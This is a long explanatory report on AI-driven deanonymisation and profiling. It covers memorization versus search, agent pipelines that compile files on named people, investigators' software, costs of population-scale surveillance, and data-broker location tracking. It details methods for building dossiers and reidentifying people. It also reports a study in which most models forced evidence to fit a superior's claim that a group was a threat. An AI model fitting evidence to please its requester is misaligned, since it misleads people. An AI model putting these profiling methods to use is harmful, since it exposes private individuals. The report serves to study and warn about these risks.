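A model may name someone from its training data rather than by working out who they are. Three open-weight models in the AgentDoxx test named 15% to 28% of the people without web search. With search on, agents sometimes typed the right name into a query before any result had mentioned it. Kimi K3 did this in 22.4% of all interviews, and in another 19.1% the name first appeared in its search results. When Wen and Li reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still named 81% of the people whose names it had typed before seeing them in results, against 25% of the other group.

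Search helped most with people whom a model could not recall. When the right name appeared in the results, the agents identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved that name for only 53% of the interviews. Most failures happened because the agents had not found the right page.

Memorization could also have helped in the Hacker News and Reddit experiments, since both sites are probably in most models' training data. Lermen and colleagues reply that more reasoning effort improved the results, so memorization alone cannot explain them. They add that if models have memorized people's posts, those people are exposed anyway.

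Later evidence weakens the first reply and strengthens the second. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gained most from extra reasoning on the 19 Reddit accounts it rated as only slightly familiar, where its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. It named about 90% of the very familiar accounts at every setting. Longer reasoning seems to help a model recall what it partly remembers, so an improvement from reasoning does not rule out memory.

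The main test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one was ever public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Anyone who can narrow the candidates to a list of names, as an employer or a government often can, would gain in the same way. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the one open-weight model in the test, identified the reviewer only 5% of the time without the list, so this skill has spread less widely than the search-based one.

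Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 new Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Given that pace of improvement, the results Lermen and colleagues got from late-2025 models probably understate what current models can do with the same accounts. A person who appears nowhere else under their real name would still need to be traced from the username to a legal name. Fable 5.2's confidence also helped indicate which answers were right. On the recent public texts, it reported a confidence of at least 25% in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

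Some clues were obvious, such as reviewers citing their own work. Among 1,559 recently published reviews in other fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did this and 17% of those who did not. Rewriting a text with another model to disguise its style cut Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%, but it hardly protected well-known fiction writers.

A model cannot have memorized a vehicle register or camera log it has never seen, so it would have to identify people in those files by search and reasoning alone. Tests in which models relied partly on memory therefore overstate how well they would identify people when fusing such data.

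### People who leave few traces

Almost everyone in these experiments had written a good deal online or had web pages about them. Those who had written less were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of recent comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, 13% of those by users with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% of those by users with none. It did so for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because developers train models more heavily on programming discussions. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in fiction, where the model identified who wrote 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads and all of those by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. Orlik posts occasionally on a local politics forum, so she would probably be safe from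 this kind of recognition. A photograph, a race time and a vehicle register exposed her, and none of these experiments included photographs or government files.

Occupation made a similar difference in the AgentDoxx interviews. Averaged over all configurations, agents correctly named 51% of professors with high confidence, but only 6% of actors. Universities publish a professor's field, post and papers, and the combination usually fits one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast. The invented interviews may also have contained more clues than real ones, because the model writing them was told to include as many facts about a person as would fit naturally in the conversation. About half of those facts appeared.

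Wen and Li also searched for the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, most of whom were ordinary workers. They accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, twice with high confidence. They matched 43 people, or 3.4%, though some matches could be wrong because an agent can repeat the same mistake in three runs. They did most of this work with GPT-5.4 mini, which was weaker than the best models in their main test, so 3.4% may be too low for current models. It is still far below the 47% to 48% that the best configurations reached on people who had introduced themselves online.

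## How cheaply can AI compile a file on a named person?

Ordinary workers are hard to identify from an interview transcript, but much easier to research once somebody has their name. An investigator can search for "Hanna Orlik" and the name of her hospital, and each page that turns up may supply another search term, such as a running club, a username or a sister's surname. Investigators have long worked this way, but language models have made the work cheaper and much more productive.

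Chen and colleagues measured the change with a program called IcebergExplorer. They chose 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, got their consent and gave the program only each person's name and main affiliation.

The program works in at most five rounds. In each round, a language model writes search queries based on the file so far. It scores the preview of each search result for relevance, novelty and the likely value of the full page, and the program opens only the pages that score well. This saves money because providers charge by the token, a unit of text of about a word or less, and a page has far more tokens than its preview. The model condenses each page, checks that it concerns the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes entries in the file. A model that accepts images examines the photographs, including any writing in the background. At the end of the round,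 the model looks for conclusions that require combining several entries and suggests where to search next. If the file shows a degree in computer science, for example, it might suggest GitHub, where programmers publish code.

Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task by hand, and the table gives their average. The number of correct facts is the product of the two columns before it.

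| Who compiled the file | Facts per person | Share correct | Correct facts | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 15 | 18 |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 89 | 21 |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 65 | 5 |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 80 | 14 |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 Coder | 19.2 | 78% | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 8.5 | 5 |

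The last row shows that repeated searching helped the same model find seven times as many correct facts inside the program as it did alone. Memory contributed almost nothing, since models without web search produced three to eight claims per person, nearly all false. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

The students made no mistakes, while the average Gemini file contained about seven false facts and the average GPT-4.1 file about 21. GPT-4.1 got 96% of the facts on people's online profiles right, but only 21% of those on their personality, values and beliefs, which a political police force would probably want most. Gemini and GPT-4o were almost always right on that subject. Finding the errors also takes human work. Chen and colleagues checked about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool, and they say this is why they stopped at 30 people.

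### Price, quantity and parallel work

Chen and colleagues put the cost of a Gemini file at less than $3. Each file took about 565,000 tokens, at $0.626 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. That would come to $2.83 if the model had written every token and $0.35 if it had only read them. The program mostly reads web pages, so the true figure is probably well below $3, not counting any search fees. Chen and colleagues also claim that a file takes under ten minutes, which fits the GPT-4o run, but the Gemini files took longer than the students did.

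At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani allowed for an FBI agent, a student's 18 minutes would cost about $15. The Gemini file cost at most a fifth as much. If less than about half of its tokens were output, it cost less than a tenth as much, which would meet Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb for when a new police technique needs legal limits. The difference is larger per correct fact, which cost about a dollar for the students and three cents or less for the program.

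The students may be a weak comparison. Chen and colleagues mention no reward for thoroughness, and a professional investigator given a whole day would surely have found more than 15 facts. The program's total also includes many small items, because the researchers counted facts at the finest level they could verify. The largest groups were accomplishments (such as publications and awards) and links to online profiles.

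Software can also compile many files at once. One student working at the measured speed would need about 304 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to compile files on a thousand people. A thousand copies of the program could in principle finish in 21 minutes for less than $3,000. Nobody has tested this, and limits on automated searching would slow it down, but an organization would not have to recruit or train anyone.

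### Why academics are an easy case

Chen and colleagues chose academics partly because so much about them is online, which makes them close to the worst case for what a program could find, and partly because facts about degrees, jobs and papers are easy to check. Much of the evidence came from university and academic websites, LinkedIn and GitHub. GitHub pages often link to their owners' other accounts, and many people used one username on several sites, so the program could use one page to find others.

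The researchers also ran the program, with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own files. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, compared with 101 per academic. The volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts, while the same model had scored 79% on academics. Accuracy may have been higher because volunteers know whether a guess about their habits is right, while a researcher has to find evidence for it. Volunteers may also have been too ready to accept plausible descriptions of themselves. Nearly a third of the web addresses in their files were dead or concerned somebody else.

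These results suggest that the method works on people outside universities, but volunteers for a privacy audit may not be typical. Neither group was chosen for having little information online, and a retired builder with a common name and no online accounts would be a much harder test.

### Stated, inferred and combined facts

Chen and colleagues sort facts into three tiers by how much effort it takes to discover them. A keyword search can find a stated fact, such as the ward on Hanna Orlik's hospital page. An inferred fact can be worked out from a single source that never mentions it, as the Melbourne blogger's city was from her hook turn. A combined fact, such as Orlik's home address, comes from putting several sources together, which is the mosaic effect.

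One volunteer's homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. Some posts had location tags from cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city and, at weekends, from a second city. Others reviewed expensive restaurants in both. By combining these details, the program worked out the volunteer's weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket. The volunteer confirmed that all of this was accurate and was shocked.

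A separate group of 60 people rated how invasive it would be for a stranger to obtain each kind of fact, in six situations that included work, dating and online gaming. The ratings rose with each tier, and combined facts scored significantly higher than inferred ones. But participants disagreed about whether profiling someone from public information was an invasion of privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to a severe one. They came from university mailing lists and academic networks, over two-thirds were men, and most knew language models well, so their views are a poor guide to public opinion.

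The same people rated subjects for sensitivity on a scale of one to seven. Health and finances scored 7.0, location 6.9 and accomplishments 3.1. Three of the four models found no health facts about any of the 30 academics, and two found no financial ones, while accomplishments filled much of every file. Many of the extra facts the program found were therefore on subjects that people rated least sensitive. But the combined facts also included people's locations and life plans, which are serious exceptions.

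### Starting from an account

An investigator can also build a file on someone without knowing their name. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested this with AutoProfiler, a system of four agents modeled on how police specialists profile offenders. A Strategist decides the next step, and a Retriever collects posts from the person's account, ten at a time. An Extractor lists facts about the person, each with its evidence and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a Summarizer merges them into the profile and resolves contradictions. The agents repeat this until no posts remain.

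AutoProfiler compiled about 86 facts per person on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier, but more than half of the facts were sensitive, including family matters and health. Users who revealed the most sensitive things tended to reveal the fewest identifying ones, which gives them some protection. For the ten most identifiable users, though, the researchers could narrow the possible LinkedIn matches to fewer than five profiles each, and to a single profile for one user.

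Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts. The program had rated 98% of them 4 or 5, and the researchers agreed with all of those. Because the users were anonymous, this check could show only that the facts followed from the posts. On 300 invented users with known traits, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 got 95% of occupations, 81% of ages and 76% of incomes right. The prompting method from *Beyond Memorization* got 74%, 69% and 67% with the same model. On Twitter accounts with known owners, 86% to 90% of GPT-4's facts were right, although another copy of GPT-4 checked the facts about celebrities.

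Splitting the work among four agents helped weaker models most. Du and colleagues masked names and places in the celebrities' posts, had AutoProfiler write a profile from what was left, and asked GPT-4 to name the person. GPT-4 identified 92% of them when all four agents were used, compared with 72% when the Extractor worked alone. With the open-weight model Llama-3, the figure rose from 60% to 86%. GPT-4 could draw on information about famous people from its training, so the test is weak evidence of how easily an ordinary user could be named.

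AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile each account. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would take about an hour and cost 50 times as much. Finding the account owner's name is a separate step, which cost Lermen and colleagues $1 to $4 per profile. If every step succeeded, profiling an anonymous account, identifying its owner and having Gemini compile a file on them would cost less than $8 in total.

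### Investigators' software and how well it works

Investigators call this kind of research, which uses publicly or commercially available information, open-source intelligence (OSINT). They had specialized software for it long before language models. According to *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, SpiderFoot automated collection from many public sources, and Maltego drew the links between people, companies and accounts. Analysts still had to notice when two spellings referred to the same person, choose between conflicting sources and write the report.

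Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, automated those remaining steps in a program and tested it on themselves, starting from only a name. It keeps every source it retrieves, merges duplicate entries, and prefers claims that several independent sources support. They found that this cleanup mattered as much as the breadth of the search because it removed outdated employers and duplicate identities. They report no error rates.

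Commercial products have moved the same way. Maltego's *What is the AI Assistant?* describes a chat tool that analyses an investigator's link chart, cleans and translates data, and helps with reports. ShadowDragon's *Link analysis with OSINT, breach data, and intelligence* advertises a product that combines public information with breached data. Penlink, an American company that sells to police and security agencies, added CoAnalyst, an assistant that answers questions about an investigator's data. Then in May 2025 it introduced a tool that lets users search images and video in plain language (Penlink, 2025).

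In June, Penlink (2026) launched CoAnalyst360, which divides an investigator's typed question into tasks and assigns them to several agents. According to Penlink, it can join phone records, intercepted calls, data from seized devices, number-plate readings, bank records, public registers and social media, and it can repeat a search every morning. These sources are much closer to the files needed to expose Hanna Orlik than those in the academic experiments, which used only the public web. The Los Angeles police already use Penlink software, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Los Angeles Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology.

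Penlink's product page advertises savings in "hours, dollars, and headcount" and says that analysts stay in charge. Its sample screens show findings marked with 87% or 92% confidence. Neither the page nor the launch announcement gives test results, so a buyer can't tell from them how often a finding marked 92% is wrong.

Independent research does little to fill this gap. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty raised concerns about hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, but only one measured how often an OSINT system did it. That system hallucinated at a rate of 4% on a dataset nobody else can use, and it failed to finish 11% of its tasks. By a comparable measure, IcebergExplorer's files on academics had a higher rate, with between 7% and 22% of their facts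 false.

Palmieri and colleagues found no shared open benchmark, so buyers cannot compare systems. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests AI services that search the web for people with particular professional profiles, identifies a similar gap in earlier benchmarks. Results also depend heavily on the type of test. In one study in the review, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72% for human experts. In another, which followed the real work of threat analysts, no model did the work adequately from start to finish. Both studies, like much of the review, concern cybersecurity, so they are only indirect evidence about compiling files on individuals.

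The review also found that researchers had tested OSINT agents only on sources they assumed to be genuine, though a target may plant false information. Chen and colleagues did test this defense by adding misleading instructions and invented facts to people's pages, but these affected IcebergExplorer in at most 0.23% of attempts.

False conclusions can also come from the person who commissions the file. Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, gave eight models invented posts, records and news about a fictional group called the CtrlZ Society. The models found no sign of a threat, and all eight rejected a suggestion that the group was extremist. The researchers then asked for an intelligence summary asserting that the group posed a credible and imminent threat. Five of the eight tended to force the evidence to fit that claim. Meta's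 model described the group as "technologically proficient, and ideologically driven". The test was small and its models are now old, but the weakness would matter in any agency where the analyst's superior has already decided who is dangerous.

### Legitimate uses

Journalists use the same methods to trace company owners, check videos and expose fraud. Indicator, a publication for digital investigators, now offers its members AI tools and training. Silverman (2026), in *Announcing the beta of OSINT Navigator*, introduced a free service that suggests tools for a given task, but argued that critical thinking matters more than any tool. Practitioners at a 2026 OSINT summit run by SANS, a security-training organization, prioritized "provenance over plausibility" and agreed that AI should speed up their work but not replace their judgement.

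Provenance matters most in court. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on execution videos from social media. Prosecutors must show where each piece of evidence came from and that nobody altered it, so a file with seven unmarked errors would do them more harm than good. An agent could still sort thousands of videos for a person to examine.

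Searches for missing people can tolerate more errors, because a false lead usually wastes only time, while missing a real one may lead to a death. Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit, organizes volunteers to look for online traces of missing people and passes what they find to the police. Sending the results to the police rather than to whoever asked is an important safeguard, since an abusive partner can also report someone missing.

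People can also have AI compile files on themselves. Three-quarters of the volunteers in Chen and colleagues' second test found information that others had published without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over the sources. The researchers then helped several of them send erasure requests, using the program's reports as evidence, and the publishers removed the original pages and the copies.

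## What would it cost to do this for a whole population?

Chen and colleagues paid less than $3 a file. At that price, files on 340 million people, about the population of the United States, would cost about $1 billion. This first estimate assumes that everyone costs as much to research as a computer scientist, that prices have not changed since the experiment, and that search engines would answer billions of automated queries. The first two assumptions probably make the estimate too high, and the third makes it too low.

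Human analysts would need far longer. The doctoral students in the same study took 18 minutes per person, which comes to 103 million hours for the whole country, or about 52,000 work-years of 2,000 hours each. At Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour, that would cost $5.2 billion, only about five times as much as the program. The Stasi employed 91,000 people in a country with a twentieth of the population, so a determined government could afford to do this once with human labour alone.

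A government that used analysts would get much less for its money, because the students found only about a sixth as many correct facts as the program. Even if the students could keep finding facts at the same speed until they matched the program, covering the country at that rate would take about 300,000 work-years and cost $30 billion. They would surely slow down once the easy facts ran out. The files would also start going out of date immediately, so the government would have to keep paying the analysts.

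The program's work is small by the standards of the AI industry. At 565,000 tokens a file, covering the whole country would take about 192 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that its marketplace, where developers buy access to many companies' models, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. At that rate, files on every American would equal five or six days of its traffic.

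### How low could the price go?

The $3 is a rounded upper limit, because the true cost depends on how many of the tokens the model writes, and newer models are cheaper. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read and from $6 to $1.20 per million written (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The average agent on OpenRouter paid about $0.12 per million tokens in November.

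| Way of making the file | Cost per file | 340 million files |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 18 minutes at $50 an hour | $15.20 | $5.2 billion |
| Program, upper limit | $3.00 | $1.0 billion |
| Program, Gemini 2.5 Pro prices | $0.35 to $2.83 | $120 million to $960 million |
| Program, GPT-5.6 Luna prices | $0.11 to $0.68 | $38 million to $230 million |
| Program, average price agents paid in November 2026 | $0.07 | $23 million |

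The estimate in the last row is probably too low. Agents mostly reread their own earlier work, which providers store and charge less for. But a program that compiles files keeps opening new pages, and new input costs nearly eight times as much as stored input, according to OpenRouter. Nobody has tested whether Luna compiles files as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weakest model in the original experiment, Qwen3 Coder, found no more correct facts than the students did.

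The program's prices exclude search fees. If each file needed 50 searches at half a cent each, which is a guess, searching would add $85 million for the country. That is more than the tokens would cost at November's average price, so further drops in token prices would save relatively little.

Files on ordinary people should also cost less to compile than files on academics. With GPT-4.1, a file on one of the 30 volunteers from varied occupations took about 499,000 tokens, compared with 681,000 for an academic. A file on someone with no online presence would cost even less, but it would be nearly empty unless the government added its own records.

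### Watching every camera

A Gemini file cited about 13 web addresses on average, so the program reads only what a search turns up. But cameras keep producing pictures even when nothing is happening. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having an AI model watch every camera feed.

Patel assumes 100 million cameras in the United States, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. Each camera would produce about 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315 to process. Processing the frames from all the cameras would take about 3 × 10^17 tokens a year and cost about $31 billion, or $93 per resident. That is more than 1,600 times as many tokens as files on everyone would take, and 100 times as many as OpenRouter handled in the year to November 2026.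 Supplying enough chips would itself be a serious problem.

The token price is realistic. Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models, charges $0.02 per million tokens for input that Google's Gemma 4 26B has already processed. It says this is a quarter of the standard price, which must therefore be about $0.08. For Qwen3-VL-30B, another model that accepts images, Doubleword charges $0.16 for an immediate answer and $0.05 for one that can take up to 24 hours. At those prices, the camera bill would be about $50 billion and $16 billion, so a government would pay about three times as much to track cars immediately as to find out a day later where they went.

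Patel counts only the tokens the model reads. If the model also wrote a 50-token note on each frame, that would add about $3 billion to the cost of the slower service and $13 billion to the cost of the immediate one, at Doubleword's prices.

The frame rate matters more. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres in the ten seconds between frames, so many cars would pass a camera without being recorded. One frame a second would catch most of them and cost ten times as much. But simple software can skip frames in which nothing has moved, which would save most of the money on a camera that faces a quiet warehouse. Nobody has measured the net effect of these two corrections on cost across real cameras.

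Describing a picture also does not identify anyone in it. The notes would record a grey hatchback outside the strike committee's hall on a Tuesday, but linking the car to Hanna Orlik would still take a number-plate reader and the vehicle register.

### Will the price fall tenfold every year?

Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, the camera bill would fall to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two, and by 2030 it might be less than the cost of remodelling the White House. Published estimates of the rate differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

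Researchers who track the price of the cheapest model able to reach a fixed test score find falls of about that size. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the price has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions at about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for far less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI had earlier found yearly falls by factors of 9 to 900, depending on the task, and doubted that the fastest would last.

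Economists who build price indexes from the whole range of models on sale find much slower falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a token of constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%. Almost all the fall came from better models entering the market at similar prices, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

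*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method but gives more weight to heavily used models, and estimates 71% a year. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices in the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years.

Applied to a starting bill of $31.5 billion, these rates give very different results:

| Estimate | Yearly price fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
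|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13 times | $2.4 billion | $190 million | $1 million |
| Patel | 10 times | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $3 million |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% | $9.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $220 million |
| Du, cheapest models | 47% | $17 billion | $8.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Zhu | 40% | $19 billion | $11 billion | $4.1 billion |

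Recent prices partly support Patel. The average price OpenRouter customers paid per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026, and Luna's price cut came at the very end of the period Zhu studied. But much of the OpenRouter drop came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and from agents rereading stored text. Neither would lower the cost of analyzing camera footage, because the model used is already cheap and every frame is new.

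Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell sharply, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers. A government that rented chips to run its own models would pay the higher rental price and would not benefit from that competition.

The tenfold rate is probably too fast for this job. Much of the price drop in the fixed-score studies comes from small models becoming able to do what once required large ones. Patel's estimate already starts with a small model that can describe a picture, so its $0.10 already includes most of that saving. The rate for the cheapest models seems a better guide, although Du's data are mainly about text and Zhu's exclude images. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost would fall from $31 billion to $4 billion in four years, which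 might well make it affordable for a government that could not afford it before.

### When most people have no match

Cheap searching is of limited use if it names the wrong people. In the main matching experiments, everyone had a true match among the candidates. In a search of a whole population, most people have none, because most people have no account on the forum in question. The base rate, π, is the share who do, and it has a large effect on precision:

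Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of people with a match whom the program links to a wrong record. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match whom the program still links to a record. The top of the fraction counts the correct links, and the bottom counts all links.

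Suppose the recall is 0.45 and both error rates are 0.005. The recall and the error rate for people who have an account are close to what the four-stage method achieved when it matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at its strictest setting. The error rate for people without an account is an assumption, because everyone in that test had a match. If 800 of the 80,000 people in Orlik's town have an account on the politics forum, π is 0.01. The program links 360 of the 800 to the correct account and 4 to the wrong one. It also links 396 of the other 79,200 people to accounts that are not theirs. Only 360 of its 760 links, or 47%, are correct.

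The same arithmetic for a country of 340 million gives:

| Share of people with a match (π) | Correct links | Wrong links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 million | 1.7 million | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 15.3 million | 1.7 million | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 47% |
| 0.001 | 153,000 | 1.7 million | 8.3% |
| 0.0001 | 15,300 | 1.7 million | 0.9% |

As the number of people worth finding shrinks, the number of wrong links stays the same because the program makes mistakes about everyone at the same rate.

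Accepting only higher-confidence matches reduces errors but misses more people. In the LinkedIn test the loss was modest, with recall falling from 54% at 90% precision to 45% at 99%. But a search for rare people needs a far stricter threshold. If one person in 10,000 has a match and the program finds 9% of those matches, it can wrongly link only about one in a million of the people without a match if 90% of its reported matches are to be correct.

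The team that developed the four-stage method reported that, on split Reddit histories, a simpler version kept a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even when only one person in 10,000 had a match. The team calculated this by putting error rates measured on 5,000 people with a match and 5,000 without into the formula, and did not run a search with so few matches. That precision requires a false-match rate of about one in a million, which a test on 5,000 people without a match cannot measure. Even if the program made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, and then only about 1.5% of its claimed matches would be right. The result shows that the method gives some true matches higher confidence than any of 5,000 false ones, which is useful to an investigator but far from a demonstration on a whole country.

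A government can also avoid the low base rate by starting from the forum's accounts and trying to identify each owner, rather than checking every resident for an account. In the table's last row, that means 34,000 searches instead of 340 million. If the government holds a file on every resident, nearly every account has a match, except those of foreigners and automated programs, so π is close to 1. At the web-searching agent's cost of $1 to $4 per person, 34,000 attempts would cost $34,000 to $136,000. An outsider without a population register can identify only people who have left enough information about themselves on the open web.

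### One person among millions

Reversing the search creates a different difficulty, because the program must pick one person out of 340 million. The same team measured how recall at 90% precision changed as it added candidates to the LinkedIn test. Recall was 82% with 100 candidates, 68% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000 and 55% with 89,000. The team fitted a line on which recall falls by about 9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates, and extended it to estimate recall of 45% at 1 million and 27% at 100 million. Extending the line to 340 million gives about 23%. A similar calculation from the split Reddit histories gave about 35% at 1 million, which the team described as a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

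The line is a weak basis for the larger figures because the biggest pool in the test is less than a thousandth of 100 million, and the measured losses are uneven. The loss was 14 points going from 100 to 1,000 candidates, but 5 points going from 1,000 to 10,000. The method also passes only the 100 most similar profiles to the reasoning model. The right person therefore has to be in the closest 0.1% of 89,000 candidates, but in the closest millionth of 100 million. A government could lengthen the shortlist, but the model would then have more plausible strangers to rule out.

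The candidates were also active forum users who had written enough for a model to profile. Many people in a national register would have almost no writing to compare, so adding their names to the pool would be a poor test of whether the method could find them.

### The costs that remain

All these estimates leave out the cost of getting the data. Public web pages are nearly free, although many sites limit automated copying. Phone records, purchase records and camera feeds belong to companies or agencies, so a government has to buy them, demand them or collect its own. Many of Patel's 100 million cameras presumably belong to shops and households and don't send footage anywhere an agency can see it.

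Storage costs little for text and a great deal for pictures. At 100 bytes a fact, files of 96 facts on every American would fill about 3.3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A year of Patel's frames, at an assumed 100 kilobytes each, would take about ten million times as much space. Keeping only a 50-token note on each frame would cut that by a factor of about 500, but then nobody could check the notes against the pictures.

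Files need updating because people move, change jobs and open new accounts. If each monthly update used a tenth of the tokens needed to create the original file, a year of updates would cost 1.2 times as much as the original files. Rebuilding every file monthly would cost up to $12 billion a year at $3 a file.

Checking the files would be the largest remaining cost. At Gemini's 7% error rate, they would contain about 2.3 billion false statements. Spending one minute checking each statement in the files, true or false, would take about 270,000 work-years, five times as long as the students would have taken to compile their shorter files. No government is likely to do that, so the errors would stay in the files until someone had a reason to look.

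A government can more easily check the people it means to act against. If one person in 10,000 has a match, spending an hour on each of the 1.7 million names would take about 860 work-years, or 1% of the Stasi's staff for a year. An independent source, such as the forum's record of who registered an account, would settle many cases, whereas rereading the same evidence would be a poor check. Unlike a private snoop, a government can compel a domestic company to hand over that record.

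Acting on the 1.7 million names would take about 13,700 work-years if two officers spent a day on each, 16 times the work of checking each name for an hour. A government that has to prove its cases in court therefore has a strong reason to check first.

A government that tolerates false accusations can skip much of this work. It can refuse someone a passport, a promotion or a university place by adding a mark to a database, which takes no officers. It can also frighten people without high precision. In the last row of the table, 99% of the people the program links to the forum have never used it. But the program would link 45% of real users to the forum and only 0.5% of everyone else, so joining would make a person about 90 times as likely to be punished. That is a strong reason to stay away. However, 1.7 million people who did nothing would resent the government, and it may not know which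 of them to fear.

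## Who sells the data, and may governments buy it?

A government may already hold a vehicle register and tax files, but companies own most records of where people go and what they read and buy. Many of those records are for sale because the advertising industry collects them to choose which ads to show each person.

### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose Daniel Prewitt, the librarian with the anonymous account, opens a free weather app at home at 7:40 in the morning. He has let the app read his phone's location to show a local forecast. The app also sells advertising space in an auction that ends before the page finishes loading.

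Code inside the app sends a request to an ad exchange, the company that runs the auction. The request includes the app's name, the phone's model and internet address, often its coordinates, and its advertising identifier, a string of 32 letters and digits assigned by the operating system. The exchange copies the request to many bidding programs, which have about a tenth of a second to bid. The winner's advertisement appears in the app. The losing bidders receive the same data, and nothing technical stops them from keeping it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that these auctions broadcast the average American's activity or location 747 times a day.

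A data broker, which collects and sells data about people who are not its customers, can take part in the auctions without meaning to win, or buy records from a company that takes part. It can also pay app makers to include code that reports the phone's position directly to the broker. Gravy Analytics, an American broker, claimed to process 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, according to a 2024 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. Gravy sold to government agencies through a subsidiary called Venntel.

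The agency typically pays for a search tool rather than a raw table. An officer draws a shape on a map around a protest, chooses an afternoon and gets a list of identifiers for the phones that were there. Selecting one brings up that phone's other recorded positions, including those from months earlier. If Prewitt's phone was at the protest, the 7:40 record shows where its owner probably sleeps.

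### Putting a name to an identifier

This data can often identify a phone's owner, although brokers call it anonymous because the identifier contains no name. A phone spends most nights at one address and most working days at another. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Kurt Partridge (2009) calculated how many American workers share the same pair of home and work locations. When both places are known to the census block, often a single city block, the median is one, so the typical worker shares the pair with no one else. The median is 21 for the larger census tract and 34,980 for the county. Advertising coordinates are often precise enough to identify the census block. A property register or people-search site then supplies the names at the home address, and if the workplace is a library, for example, its staff page shows which of those people works there.

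Some companies sell matches between advertising identifiers and email addresses. The addresses are often hashed, meaning a formula has turned each one into a fixed string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, so two companies that hash their customer lists can still match them, and anyone who has Prewitt's email address can compute his string.

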